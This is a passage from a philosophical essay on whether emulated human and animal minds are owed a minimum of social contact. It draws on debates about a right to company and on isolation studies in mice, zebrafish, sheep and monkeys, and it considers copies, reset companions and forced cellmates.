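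The state could try to force people to befriend Gertraud, or pay them to do it. Valentini thinks coercion would be illiberal, and that either policy would require officials to pry into private lives and publicly mark some citizens as unlikeable. Neither policy would create friendship either, because friendship has to be able to survive a change in circumstances. If Mike would drop Joe as soon as Joe lost his money, Mike is not Joe's friend now. Someone who visits Gertraud only to avoid a fine is not her friend for the same reason. Nor does any particular stranger owe her friendship, since each could reasonably ask why it should be him and not her butcher.

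A third Gertraud is lovely, but has fled a war to a country where everyone is prejudiced against her people. Valentini accepts that people who know this Gertraud wrong her if only prejudice keeps them from befriending her. Even then, she thinks the state should not enforce their duty to her.

Couto replies that Valentini has misread the 2013 article, which never claimed a right to friends. The right Couto herself defends is more ambitious, but it is a right to opportunities, which Grumpy Gertraud can have and waste. Before Valentini wrote, Brownlee had answered a related doubt by arguing that people have more control over their affections than it assumes, and that a duty, such as the duty to be a good parent, can exist even when nobody can fulfil it all the time. Brownlee also holds that a right can exist before anyone has settled who must do what about it. Collins objects that a right is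 incomplete until its holder knows what she can demand. Collins instead suggests a specific duty to associate with a person who has nobody, if you can and no one else will. The contact could be brief and occasional, provided it was decent.

In the discussion Cornelissen edited, the philosopher Martin O'Neill raised a similar worry about Captain Boycott, a rapacious land agent whom villagers in part of County Mayo shunned in 1880. O'Neill did not think they had owed Boycott conversation. Brownlee answered that Boycott had somewhere else to go, since plenty of people in England were on his side. A man like Gregory Smith had nowhere else to go, which gave him a stronger claim to company.

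Valentini's objection mostly does not apply to the emulated woman, because she has nowhere else to go either. Valentini deliberately considers capable adults who have every other freedom. The woman cannot leave her room or invite anyone into it, so the laboratory is keeping her from company, which is much worse than failing to befriend her. But the objection does limit what the laboratory could provide. It could let her sister in, find volunteers and pay people to visit, but it could not provide her with a friend.

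### Isolation as a kind of hunger

People in this debate often compare social contact to food, and one experiment tested how far the comparison holds. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 40 people after ten hours without food and after ten hours of total social isolation, while they looked at images related to food and to social contact. Thirty-six of them felt lonelier after the isolation than when it began. A midbrain region involved in motivation responded to social images after isolation much as it responded to food images after fasting. Activity in other regions, in the striatum and cortex, differed between the two cravings.

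The participants were alone for only ten hours and knew they could go home, so we can learn little about lasting harm from the result. But it suggests that a lack of company produces a specific drive to find some, even in people who haven't been alone long enough to fall ill. A later study, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, partly supports the comparison with hunger. Loneliness and the desire for contact rose with each hour alone, but going without food had almost twice as large an effect on hunger as isolation had on loneliness.

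The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for a social floor. According to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, the craving response in Tomova's experiment was weaker in participants who scored high on chronic loneliness. If long loneliness blunts the craving, a person who has gone without company for years may seem to need it less. A laboratory that used craving to decide how many visitors the woman needed could then leave her alone until her craving faded and conclude that she needed none. At a speed ratio of 1,000, she could go through the ten hours of isolation in Tomova's experiment in 36 seconds of real time.

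The experiment measured the effects of isolation but did not establish what would relieve it. NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, says the researchers thought a vital next question was how much social interaction, and what kind, would be enough.

### Three accounts of what the floor protects

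These arguments mix three purposes that company might serve. On an experience account, the minimum protects people from the misery of being alone. Cacioppo's definition of loneliness as perceived isolation fits this account, as do the feelings in Tomova's experiment. On a brain-function account, the minimum keeps a social brain in working order, as in the second step of Brownlee's argument. On a real-relation account, it protects a person's connection with somebody who knows and responds to her. Couto's hired friend suggests this account, and so does the need to contribute, because a person can't matter to someone who is only pretending that she does.

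Usually all three go together, but an emulation's operators could separate them. Suppose the woman's sister, who talks with her every evening, has to go away for a year. The laboratory might weaken the circuits that make the woman miss people and leave her without company. She would feel fine, so by the experience account, nothing is wrong. But she would have no one to talk to, and her ability to follow a conversation or read a face might decline from lack of use.

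The laboratory might instead hire an actor to imitate the sister so well that the woman never noticed. She would be happy and get as much practice at conversation as before. Only the real-relation account implies that something is wrong, because her sister is gone and the person in her place is doing a job. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users whatever experiences they like, raises the same doubt about whether feelings are all that matter.

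In a third case, the laboratory passes on one letter a week from the real sister and allows no other contact. The relation survives, and each letter may mean a great deal. But the woman is lonely for most of the week and uses few of her social abilities, so this is too little contact on the other two accounts.

The letters show that a real relation is not enough for a minimum of company, and the weakened circuits are a strong argument against relying on feelings alone. The case of the actor is harder to judge because it also involves a lie. Many people would think the laboratory had seriously wronged the woman, but part of that wrong is the lie, which would still wrong her if she had a dozen real friends. To find out whether she also lacks company, one would have to ask whether an actor she knew to be an actor could be enough.

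### Whether the right passes to an emulation

Brownlee calls the right she defends a human right, and an emulation is not a living member of the human species. How much this matters depends on where human rights come from. Brownlee mostly relies on the view that a right exists when someone has an interest strong enough to put others under a duty, and that it lasts as long as the interest does. She uses this view to defend prisoners' right to company, since they need company no less after committing a crime. The same reasoning covers an emulation: if the woman can feel, and still has the needs of the brain she came from, her interest in company is as strong as it was before, and it is hard to see why the material that runs her mind should weaken it.

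Couto notes two other views. Some philosophers hold that human rights express a basic moral status, whatever good the rights do. An emulation would share that status if it depends on being able to reason and feel, but not if it depends on belonging to the human species. Others hold that political practice creates human rights, in which case emulations would have none until governments or courts recognised them. Until then, the laboratory might still be wrong to isolate the woman, but she could not call it a breach of her human rights.

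Even on Brownlee's view, an interest in company may not be enough to establish a right to it. Valentini, following Frances Kamm, says you may have a duty to save a drowning stranger without the stranger having a right to be saved. She allows that a special relationship can give the person in need such a right. A laboratory's relationship with an emulated mind is as special as almost any, because the laboratory made the mind, houses it and can switch it off.

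Parts of Brownlee's argument are weaker when applied to an emulated mind. Isolation gradually ruins a prisoner's abilities, but an operator with a saved copy could restore the woman's abilities whenever they slipped. An argument that depended only on harm to brain function would then permit long isolation followed by a repair, even though she would still have gone through the isolation. An interest that grounds a right can also disappear. If the laboratory edited out her need for company, an account based purely on her needs would seem to imply that she had lost the right as well. Couto's horror at the pill against close relationships suggests that many people would reject this, and would say the editing had taken something from her even if she no longer missed it.

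Brownlee might also have doubts about who could provide the company. According to Coverdale, Brownlee calls online contact and contact with non-human beings "imperfect", because they may ease the pain of being alone without meeting the need, and leaves open whether they are acceptable. Coverdale thinks this undervalues online friendship. This question is about what satisfies the right, and the woman could have the right whatever the answer.

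### What remains for animals

Some of this argument does not apply to animals. Brownlee appeals to respect for people as reasoning beings, and she argues elsewhere that strangers owe each other some acknowledgement. A mouse cannot demand acknowledgement or resent its absence. But she borrows her term for human beings, "obligatorily gregarious", from zoology, and social need is common among animals. In *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits*, for example, adolescent rodents that spent a week alone sought more contact afterwards.

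Being unable to claim a right does not seem to rule out having one. Brownlee thinks the case for a right to company is easiest to make for babies, who cannot claim anything. Part of her reason is that neglect damages the adults they will become. That has no full parallel in a mouse, but neglect is also bad for a baby now. If the right comes from interests, an emulated animal that suffers when alone has at least some claim on whoever runs it. People who prefer to keep the word "right" for persons could still accept a duty to the animal.

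The experience and brain-function accounts apply to animals almost unchanged. The real-relation account applies in a weaker form, since two animals that groom each other and sleep side by side have a relationship even if neither can think about it. The access account has to change more. A person can refuse a visitor for reasons she can explain, and her refusal deserves respect. An animal can move away from a companion, and its keeper should notice when it does, but it cannot decide to live as a hermit. Its keeper would therefore have to provide company, as parents do for a baby, and not just offer it.

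## What registers as company for an animal, and what an emulated animal would need

An animal can't say whether the company it is given meets its needs, so researchers usually measure how eagerly it seeks others after time alone and, more recently, what its brain does while it is alone. Some of the most detailed work is on mice. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found one set of brain cells that is active when a mouse is alone and another that is active when it has company. They then showed that a tube lined with fake fur could affect both sets of cells.

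### Social rebound

Researchers at Harvard took pairs of adult mouse sisters that shared a cage and housed one of each pair alone for up to five days. On the first, third and fifth day, they put the two back together for ten minutes and timed how long the isolated mouse spent approaching her sister, sniffing her, crawling under her, touching noses and grooming. Isolated mice did more of this than they had before the separation. This increase is called social rebound, and the researchers used it to estimate how much need for company had built up. They studied only females, because males tend to fight or mate after isolation.

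Rebound grew stronger the longer a mouse was isolated, from the first hours up to the fifth day. All six strains in the study showed it, weakly in two, moderately in three and strongly in one, FVB. The isolated mice did not investigate objects more than usual or score as more anxious in standard tests, so they seem to have wanted company in particular. They also cared which mice they were with, and were less drawn to strangers than group-housed mice were. Given a choice, they spent more time near three cagemates than near one, which group-housed mice did not do.

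Rebound shows how much a mouse wants company when her isolation ends but little about what the days before were like, so keeping it low is a poor definition of a social floor for an emulated mouse. Rebound stops growing after about five days, so a mouse who has been alone for ten days looks much like one who has been alone for five. It also fades quickly. An hour with a sister satisfied the need that had built up over five days, so an operator who arranged one such hour every five days could keep resetting the measure while the mouse spent more than 99 per cent of her life alone.

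### The cells behind the need

Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the need for company in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and sleep. They implanted tiny lenses to watch individual neurons in one part of it while mice were alone and then with a cagemate. Some neurons were active during isolation, went quiet as soon as the cagemate arrived and became active again when she left. Liu and colleagues called these isolation neurons. A separate group, the reunion neurons, did the reverse. These connect directly to the isolation neurons and about 80 per cent of them are inhibitory, so company probably quiets isolation neurons partly by activating reunion neurons. The brain controls appetite with a similar pair of opposed cell groups.

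Both groups of cells seem to respond selectively. In four mice, the cells' response to a cagemate differed from their response to food, a pup, a castrated male or an unfamiliar female from another strain.

The team then used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch the cells on and off. When they activated the isolation neurons of a mouse who already had plenty of company, she sought more. Mice also avoided a chamber where the researchers activated these neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Activating the isolation neurons for longer before a reunion produced a larger rebound, as longer isolation would have, and silencing them produced a smaller one. Activating the reunion neurons of an isolated mouse also made the rebound smaller, and mice preferred to stay in a chamber where the researchers did this.

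An operator running an emulated mouse could hold the activity of its isolation neurons at zero in software, without surgery. A mouse that had spent a month alone might then greet her sister as if they had parted that morning. The experiments that silenced these neurons with light already come close to this, because they reduced the animals' apparent need for company without providing anything to meet it.

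Isolation also affects mice in several ways, through different pathways. Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to the habenula, an area involved in unpleasant feelings, made mice avoid a place but did not change how they ate or socialised. Stimulating their connections to an area that controls appetite made mice eat less but was not unpleasant. Mice given a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors during isolation had a weaker rebound, seeking less contact afterwards. A substitute for company might therefore relieve one effect and leave the others. An emulation without oxytocin, as in models that leave out neuromodulators, might also seem to need less company than the original mouse only because it was an inaccurate copy.

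### Why the mouse needs touch

Liu and colleagues next investigated how a mouse senses that she has company. Sight seems to matter little, since FVB mice, which gradually go blind, rebounded just as much as a version of the strain with normal vision.

To test hearing and smell, the team put a plastic divider with thin slots across a cage of three sister mice, leaving one alone on her side and two on the other. For three days she could hear and smell them but not touch them. When she was reunited with one of them, she rebounded about as much as mice that had spent the three days caged alone. The comparison rests on seven mice with dividers and six without, too few to rule out that the sounds and smells helped a little. But contact through the divider, which is much like prisoners shouting to each other through cell vents, clearly left most of the need for company unmet, at least in mice.

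Two further experiments suggest that touch matters. When the researchers gave isolated mice a drug that dulls the sense of touch, the mice took longer to satisfy their need for contact with cagemates. But mice bred without certain touch neurons showed a smaller rebound in socializing than normal after three days alone. The results probably differ because a mouse that loses touch as an adult still needs it but has trouble getting it, while one that grows up without it develops a weaker social drive.

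An emulated mouse's brain would usually come from an animal that had grown up with working skin. If her virtual body had crude skin or none, she would get very little from other mice, however many shared her virtual cage. An operator who wanted to give her company would have to start by simulating fur, warmth and pressure in enough detail for her touch neurons to respond.

### The fur tunnel

If touch matters so much, something soft might partly substitute for a companion. The idea goes back to Harry Harlow, whose infant monkeys preferred clinging to a cloth-covered dummy over a wire one. Liu and colleagues offered mice two plastic tunnels, one bare and one with a soft lining. After a day alone, FVB mice ran through the soft tunnel more often than the bare one, while group-housed mice had no preference. The isolated mice did not linger in the soft tunnel, so they probably weren't looking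 for warmth or shelter.

The team then tested whether the soft tunnel reduced the need for company. Each mouse spent 24 hours alone, met a cagemate for five minutes, made 30 crossings of either a fur-lined or a bare plastic tunnel, and met the cagemate again. The crossings took about ten minutes, with no other mouse present. Mice that had run through the fur-lined tunnel sought less contact at the second meeting than at the first, while those that had run through the bare one sought about as much as before.

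Both groups had met a cagemate first, so that meeting cannot explain the difference between them, but it does mean that the fur was tested on top of a little real company. Another version of the experiment avoids this by keeping mice alone for a day with either a soft or a bare tunnel in the cage. Those with the soft tunnel rebounded less afterwards.

The fur also affected the cells. The researchers recorded from mice who had been alone for three days while they ran freely through fur-lined tunnels. Soft touch inhibited over 90 per cent of the 15 isolation neurons, which seem to make isolation unpleasant, but excited only about 35 per cent of the 27 reunion neurons, which are active when a mouse is with a real sister. These samples are small, but if the difference holds in larger ones, the tunnel was better at relieving loneliness than at standing in for another mouse.

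The result may not hold for all mice. C57 mice, a very common laboratory strain with a more moderate rebound, showed no preference for the soft tunnel even after a longer isolation. Liu and colleagues suggest that touch may contribute less to social need in that strain. The experiments also provide no evidence about males, and mice were left with a soft tunnel for at most 24 hours.

### A quiet signal does not prove there is company

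The mice in the tunnel were alone, but two measures that an operator would naturally use, rebound and the activity of the isolation neurons, improved much as they do when a sister returns. An operator who watched only these measures could put virtual fur in a virtual cage, see the signals fall and report that the social floor had been met.

The operator would be partly right. If the isolation neurons make being alone unpleasant, quieting them probably spares the mouse some misery, which is most of what matters on an experience account of the floor. It would be decent to give a fur tunnel to any mouse that had to spend a night alone.

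But signals of need exist because they usually lead an animal to something else that is good for it. A starving animal given a drug that removes its appetite feels better but goes on starving. It is less clear what the equivalent of starvation is for an animal without company. Liu and colleagues note that isolation leads to abnormal behaviour and more disease in many species. If these harms come from a lack of touch, contact with fur might prevent them. If they come from losing what other animals do, such as playing, quarrelling and making up, or sharing the work of raising young, fur would hide the harm while it continued.

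An animal's signs of stress can also fade without any substitute for company. In *Social isolation disrupts hippocampal neurogenesis in young non-human primates*, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose early in the marmosets' isolation and then gradually fell before they rejoined their families. Someone who measured it only towards the end might have thought the marmosets were getting used to being alone. But according to the study's title, isolation disrupted the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory.

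### What fish respond to

Fish can accept even less than fur as company, at least in some respects. Zebrafish start to swim in groups, or shoals, at between ten and twenty days old. Larsch and Baier (2018), in *Biological Motion as an Innate Perceptual Mechanism Driving Social Affiliation*, projected black dots onto a screen near single young fish. A fish would shoal for hours with a dot that moved in the short bursts typical of a swimming zebrafish, even though the dot lacked a fish's shape and markings.

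According to the Max Planck Society's *How to recognise your own kind*, it also made no difference whether the dot reacted to the fish or moved independently. Fish raised alone followed the dot too, so the response seems to be innate. Larsch and Baier found no sign that real shoaling depends on partners adjusting to each other. A young zebrafish may therefore not need its neighbours to respond, at least for shoaling, which weakens the objection that a simulated companion would not really be responding to the fish.

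Real fish affect a zebrafish's brain in some ways that dots don't. *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit* (Kappel, Förster and colleagues, 2022) mapped brain activity in 21-day-old zebrafish after they had swum with real fish, with dots that moved like fish, or with nothing. Dots and real fish activated many of the same areas, but activity in several areas, mostly in the hypothalamus, changed significantly only with real fish. The researchers think these areas may deal with threat or stress and may depend on smell, water movement or details that a dot lacks. With only six to eight fish in each condition, the study could easily have missed weaker responses to the dots.

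Zebrafish also detect company through the movement of water. Anneser, Alcantara and colleagues (2020), in *The neuropeptide Pth2 dynamically senses others via mechanosensation*, found that isolation sharply lowers the activity of *pth2*, a gene for a signalling molecule in the brain. Its activity depends on how many other fish are nearby. In isolated fish, it recovers significantly after half an hour with others, and the Max Planck Society's *What social distancing does to a brain* (2020) adds that after 12 hours it matches that of fish raised in company. The gene responds to the water movements other fish make, not to the sight or smell of them. Fish sense these movements through the lateral line, a row of motion detectors along the body. When the team used a motor to move the water as a swimming zebrafish does, *pth2* activity recovered in fish that were still alone.

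These studies suggest that a zebrafish has at least two separate ways of registering others. A lone fish could shoal with a dot for hours while its *pth2* stayed low. In a tank with a motor, its *pth2* would recover, but it would have nothing to follow. An operator who checked only shoaling or only *pth2* could conclude that a fish had enough company when it still lacked one form of it.

In *Alone in a crowd*, Venuto, Smith and colleagues (2022) raised zebrafish larvae born without a working lateral line, which senses water movement, among other larvae. At four days old, the impaired larvae had on average about ten brain cells with detectable *pth2* activity, compared with about thirty in their normal siblings. The researchers concluded that these larvae experience "a form of isolation" even in a group. The same could easily happen to an emulated fish. If the programmers simulated how the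 other fish looked but not how they moved the water, part of its brain could not detect them.

*pth2* may not measure loneliness. When Venuto and colleagues isolated the larvae that lacked a lateral line, *pth2* fell further, so some other sense must also contribute. Four-day-old zebrafish are also too young to shoal, and Kappel and colleagues note that fish of about that age mostly keep away from each other. At that age the gene may track how crowded the water is, whether or not the fish likes having others nearby.

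### Sheep, monkeys and flies

Pictures can substitute for company in sheep. In *Face pictures reduce behavioural, autonomic, endocrine and neural indices of stress*, da Costa, Leigh and colleagues (2004) isolated sheep and showed them pictures of sheep they knew, of goats or of upside-down triangles. China Daily's *Sheep put brave face on stress* (2004) reports that the researchers tested 40 sheep, each alone in a darkened barn. When the sheep saw familiar sheep, they bleated less, moved about less and had lower heart rates and stress hormone levels. Activity fell in brain regions linked to fear and rose in regions that process faces and control emotion.

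A photograph of a flockmate presumably helps a sheep because she has lived with that flockmate, whereas a soft lining works on a mouse's skin whether or not it reminds her of another animal. Da Costa and colleagues recommend pictures only for isolation that cannot be avoided. According to the abstract, stress was lower with familiar faces than with the other pictures, which doesn't mean that the sheep were calm. An operator could reasonably show an emulated sheep pictures of its flock while he repaired the server that ran the flock, but the study doesn't support keeping a sheep alone and giving it pictures instead of company.

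In 1959, Harry Harlow and Robert Zimmermann reported that infant rhesus monkeys separated from their mothers formed a strong, lasting attachment to a dummy mother covered in soft cloth. This is the best-known case of an animal becoming attached to a substitute. The infants ran to the cloth mother, so it was a success if that is the only test.

As adults, monkeys that Harlow's laboratory had raised with a cloth mother and no other monkeys were often fearful or aggressive towards others and rarely mated normally. Many of the females who did have young neglected or attacked them. These problems came from growing up without a real mother or playmates, and the cloth could not make up for either. The monkeys' attachment to the cloth did not predict them, because an infant can be strongly attached to something that teaches it nothing about living with other monkeys.

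Much less is known about flies. Liu and colleagues cite 2021 research which found that long isolation makes fruit flies sleep less and show signs of starvation. So even an insect's body can respond to the absence of others. This doesn't show that the fly minds being alone, or identify what a fly gets from other flies that lets it sleep.

### The case for a simulated companion

The substitutes in these experiments were crude: a tube, a dot, a motor, a photograph and a dummy. A simulated companion for an emulated animal could be far better. A program could control a warm, furry virtual mouse that followed the emulated mouse around, slept against her, groomed her and squeaked when she stepped on it. None of these studies tested a companion like that. But if a lined tube can lower a mouse's need for company in ten minutes, a companion that also moves and responds would presumably lower it further.

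The strongest argument for allowing this is that it would not betray any belief the animal holds. The actor in the last section wronged the emulated woman partly because she believed he was her sister and would have felt cheated if she had learned the truth. A mouse has no comparable belief about whether her companion has feelings. The fish may in some sense be mistaken about the dot, but it doesn't trust the dot, and nobody could humiliate it by explaining the mistake. Couto's point about the friend who turns out to have been paid likewise has little force for an animal that has no concept of motives.

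A simulated companion that feels nothing might also prevent suffering. Without one, an operator might have to run a second emulated mouse to meet the first one's social needs, and the second mouse could be frightened, bored or hurt by the experiment. Anyone who follows Sandberg's rule, and treats an emulated mouse as though she may feel what a real one does, has to treat the second mouse the same way.

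### The case against

The mouse and fish studies exposed animals to a substitute for at most about a day, while an emulated animal might run for years, or for many subjective years if it ran fast. Harlow's monkeys show that a substitute can seem adequate in every early test and still prove inadequate over a lifetime. The risk is greatest for young animals, because they learn how to behave from others. An emulation copied from an adult brain would already have learned most of this and would need company mainly to maintain it.

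Animals also do things for each other. When two mice groom, each affects the other and has to put up with a partner who sometimes wants something else. A program could imitate this, but its designers would have to know which parts mattered, and the experiments suggest that people guess badly. They suggest that hearing and smelling her sisters doesn't comfort a mouse behind a divider, and that a fish doesn't sense its shoal mainly by sight, though it would have been natural to assume the opposite in both cases. An operator who gives an emulated mouse a second real mouse doesn't have to know what matters about mice.

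This also means that a simulated companion saves less than it seems to. It would be hard to write a program that could pass for a mouse to another mouse for months. A laboratory able to emulate one mouse could presumably emulate a second with little extra work beyond paying for the computing. The operator might still prefer the program because it felt nothing, but could seldom claim to have no alternative.

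The real-relation account gives a further reason for doubt, though how strong it is depends on the animal. Two mice who sleep in a heap have a relationship of a sort, which a mouse asleep against a program lacks. If the mouse cannot care about the difference, it is hard to explain why it should matter to her welfare. Liu and colleagues' isolated mice preferred a group to a single cagemate and lost interest in strangers, so they cared which mice they were with, but this doesn't show that they would care if a cagemate felt nothing. Monkeys, which form lasting attachments and spend years learning how others behave, are more likely to notice if a companion never wants anything from them.

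### What would be enough for each animal

A simulated companion would probably be enough for an emulated fruit fly. There is no good evidence that a fly needs companions that can feel, and existing virtual flies are unlikely to have minds that could miss company. If a future fly emulation were a better candidate for such a mind, its operator could check whether a simulated companion restored its normal sleep and feeding. That would be a modest test, but a stricter one would be hard to justify without knowing more about flies.

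A simulated shoal could probably be enough for a zebrafish too, if it supplied both kinds of signal. The virtual fish would have to move in bursts and push the water as they moved, and the emulated fish would need a lateral line to feel the water move. There should be several virtual fish, since both the attraction of a shoal and the level of *pth2* rise with the number of fish. This is less certain for adults, because the evidence on dots comes from young fish and some brain areas responded only to real fish.

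A mouse should have another mouse for company. The fur tunnel shows that touch can relieve part of her need, and her operator should use it whenever she has to be alone, but a day's relief in females of one strain is weak grounds for keeping her alone for life. A full simulated companion might be enough. To test this, an operator would have to keep a mouse with one for weeks, compare her health and behaviour with those of mice kept together, and then let her choose between the program and a real cagemate. He would also have to leave her isolation neurons unaltered, because if he reduced her need for company, she would pass the test however poor the companion was. Sheep should get at least the same protection, with familiar faces for short separations.

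A simulated monkey would not be enough company for an emulated monkey, especially an infant. It could be a comfort at night or during a repair, as the cloth mother presumably was. But an infant still has to learn how to live with others, so a program should not be its only companion. An adult that has already learned this should not have to spend its life with only a program for company either.

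## Contact with other emulations, including copies

A second emulated mouse is safer company for an emulated mouse than a program is, and the same is probably true of people. Suppose the laboratory also runs an emulation of a retired schoolteacher, a man the woman never knew in life. Both emulations run at the same speed, and they meet most afternoons in a virtual garden. This kind of company is the easiest to defend, but it becomes harder to defend when the laboratory copies companions, resets them or locks them in.

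### Two people in a garden

Their afternoons together meet nearly all the Essex criteria. They can see each other's faces, talk for hours, change the subject and notice when the other is low, and nobody has sent the schoolteacher to test her. Because they run at the same speed, an hour for her is an hour for him. If the laboratory paused them both over a weekend, they would resume mid-sentence on Monday without noticing a gap.

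Fast emulations would need to run fairly close together. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy run mostly by emulations, which he calls ems. He estimates that two ems running 1,000 times as fast as humans can meet well in virtual reality if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. The figure makes sense because people take roughly a tenth of a second to react. An em at that speed would react in a ten-thousandth of a second, just long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back.

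Directness is the hardest criterion to apply here because software carries every word and glance between them, but their contact meets it. A telephone call counts as mediated because the phone is an extra link that carries much less than the two people would get from being in a room together. The software in the garden is not an extra link, because the woman also sees the trees, the table and her own hands through it, as a biological person does through light and nerves. The laboratory also isn't withholding a more direct way for them to meet. Their contact would be mediated in the relevant sense if the laboratory put a virtual glass screen across the garden or let them exchange only typed messages.

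The laboratory can alter their conversation as it passes between them, which a prison cannot do to people talking face to face in a visiting room. It could delay the schoolteacher's words, soften his insults or cut any mention of the laboratory, and neither of them might notice. If it did this often, the woman would partly be talking to her operators. A standard for emulations would therefore have to forbid operators from altering what emulations say to each other, which would be hard to enforce from outside.

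### If emulations feel nothing

Some people will object that two emulations together in a garden are only programs and can't be company for each other. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) complains that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes an extreme version of the view that "ems are just as human as you or me".

Doubt about whether emulations can feel gives little reason to reject them as company for each other. The same laboratory built the woman and the schoolteacher by the same method, so if she can feel, he almost certainly can too. If emulations feel nothing, he is no company for her, but she isn't lonely and nobody owes her any company. Even someone who puts the chance that emulations feel at one in ten should accept this argument.

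Doubt about whether a companion feels anything matters more when the two emulations were built differently. If the laboratory modelled the woman's neurons in full detail but simplified the schoolteacher's to save money, he might talk like a friend and feel nothing. An operator should model a companion at least as faithfully as the person the companion is meant for.

### Harder cases

The schoolteacher has his own point of view and his own news, he and the woman build up a history together, and either can go home. These things are easy to take for granted, but software makes it possible to remove some of them and keep the rest.

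| Companion | Another point of view | News to exchange | Shared history | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made a minute ago | Barely | None | The same memories, but none of each other | Up to the laboratory |
| Copy that has lived apart for years | Yes | Plenty | Only from before the split | Yes, if each has a home elsewhere |
| Companion reset before each visit | Yes | His never changes | Only she remembers it | He can leave, but cannot decide to stay away |
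| Companion forced on her | Yes | Soon runs out | Grows, perhaps into a grudge | None |
| Sealed pair who like each other | Yes | Soon runs out | Grows | None |

Hanson's forecast is the most detailed account of life among copies. He expects employers to copy whole teams at once, and the members to work, socialise and retire together. But he calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses" in the book's *Introduction*, and they concern a competitive market in which most emulations are copies of about a thousand unusually productive people. The woman is not one of those people, so his forecast is more useful as a source of cases than as evidence of how she would feel.

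### A copy made a minute ago

The quickest way to find the woman a companion would be to copy her. The copy would start with exactly her memories and habits, then have its own experiences. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

Either way, after a minute the two have little to offer each other, since they differ mainly in which chair they woke up in. Neither can tell the other a new story, and each could guess most of the other's answers. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, understanding each other's personalities and interests, and a history of past interaction. The copy understands the woman perfectly, but their shared memories, such as those of her sister, include no time spent with each other. They may not be loyal to each other either. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and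 the Evolution of Superorganisms*, allows that a person might care about copies made from her in the future but not about "copy-siblings", who came from the same original.

A new copy of an emulated woman could hold her hand or play cards with her. But if she has had no visitors for a year, the copy will also remember a year without visitors. The laboratory would then have two lonely people who miss the same sister, so it should not be able to meet the minimum requirement for social contact by copying her.

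### A copy that has lived apart

A copy that has spent ten years elsewhere is much better company. She has made other friends, perhaps changed her mind about the sister, and can tell the woman how her life might have gone. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a laboratory could produce such a copy in less than four days of clock time. But she would need company and things to do during those years, because ten years alone in an empty room would give her hardly any news and would be a serious wrong to her.

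Hanson described a similar case in *Help Me Imagine*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Your close-knit community agreed to be copied a hundred times, and five years later you have to decide how much you want to know about the other versions. You might want nothing to do with them, or you might want to know how many copies of your marriage have survived. Hanson notes that you would learn almost nothing from an exact copy doing exactly the same things, and might learn little of use from one too different from you. The second limit seems to matter less for company than for advice, since the schoolteacher is nothing like the woman and she enjoys his visits.

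Identical twins are the nearest human comparison. Segal (2017), in *Twin Mythconceptions*, reports that they are on average socially closer and more emotionally involved with each other than fraternal twins. The philosopher Helena de Bres, a twin herself, told Prospect that twins can feel a blurring of identity. She also said that she and her sister felt more connected after meeting over coffee to discuss a book about twins. So being very alike doesn't seem to stop people from being good company for each other. But most twins grew up together, and none remembers having been the other, so the comparison is weakest for a copy who has only just met the woman.

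Copies might also complicate each other's relationships. Hanson predicts that ems will trust their clan (all the copies of one original person) more than people today trust their families or identical twins. But he also thinks clans will bond better if their members avoid meeting directly, and that having only one member in each social setting will keep relations simple. For example, if the woman's sister has one free hour each evening, both the woman and her copy will want it, because both remember growing up with her. A copy who has lived apart should count as company if both want to meet, but she should have her own home and friends and come as a visitor.

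### A companion who is reset

Suppose the laboratory saves the schoolteacher's state when he is rested, cheerful and curious, and restores it before every visit. Shulman explains that employers might likewise save an emulation at its most productive, run a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Replacing copies often would also stop their values from drifting. Hanson expects that employers may revert depressed or lovesick ems to an earlier version instead of trying to cure them. An operator could use the same method to keep the schoolteacher from ever getting bored with the woman.

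The Essex criteria apply to one visit at a time, and any one of his visits may be excellent. But after forty visits, the woman knows all his stories and he still introduces himself at the gate. Hanson similarly expects that it will be easy to meet famous ems but hard to get them to remember you.

People who visit relatives with severe memory loss don't consider the visits empty, but they usually remember a life together from before the illness, and nobody caused the illness for convenience. The woman and the schoolteacher never had a life together. He can give her an afternoon of conversation, as a stranger on a train might, but she can't become his friend or matter to him after he goes home. Reset visits might therefore count as everyday contact, but the laboratory should not rely on them for all of it.

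Hanson raised a related objection to Shulman's proposal in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that a central em that allows only brief copies of itself may have no easy way to combine what they learn at different tasks. Losing what was learned is an even bigger problem for a companion, whose work is mostly getting to know somebody. The schoolteacher could read notes on his earlier visits, but letting him remember them would be simpler.

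Resetting also takes away most of his power to refuse. He can walk out of the garden today, but if he decides never to come back, the laboratory erases the decision and he returns tomorrow as willing as before.

Philosophers disagree about whether resetting the schoolteacher is worse than making him forget. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. On some views, deleting an emulation and starting last night's copy is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. On others, deleting the schoolteacher kills him, so each of the woman's afternoons involves a death.

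### A companion she did not choose

Many American prisons force company on segregated prisoners by putting two in a cell, a practice known as double celling. The Marshall Project's *The Deadly Consequences of Solitary With a Cellmate* (2016), an investigation with NPR, describes two men at Menard prison in Illinois who shared a cell built for one, about 1.4 metres wide and 3.3 metres long. According to the investigation's figures, quoted in Gawker's *Thousands of Prisoners Are Doubled Up in Claustrophobic Solitary Cells*, at least 18 states double-cell some of their segregated prisoners. More than 80 per cent of the 10,747 federal prisoners in solitary had a cellmate.

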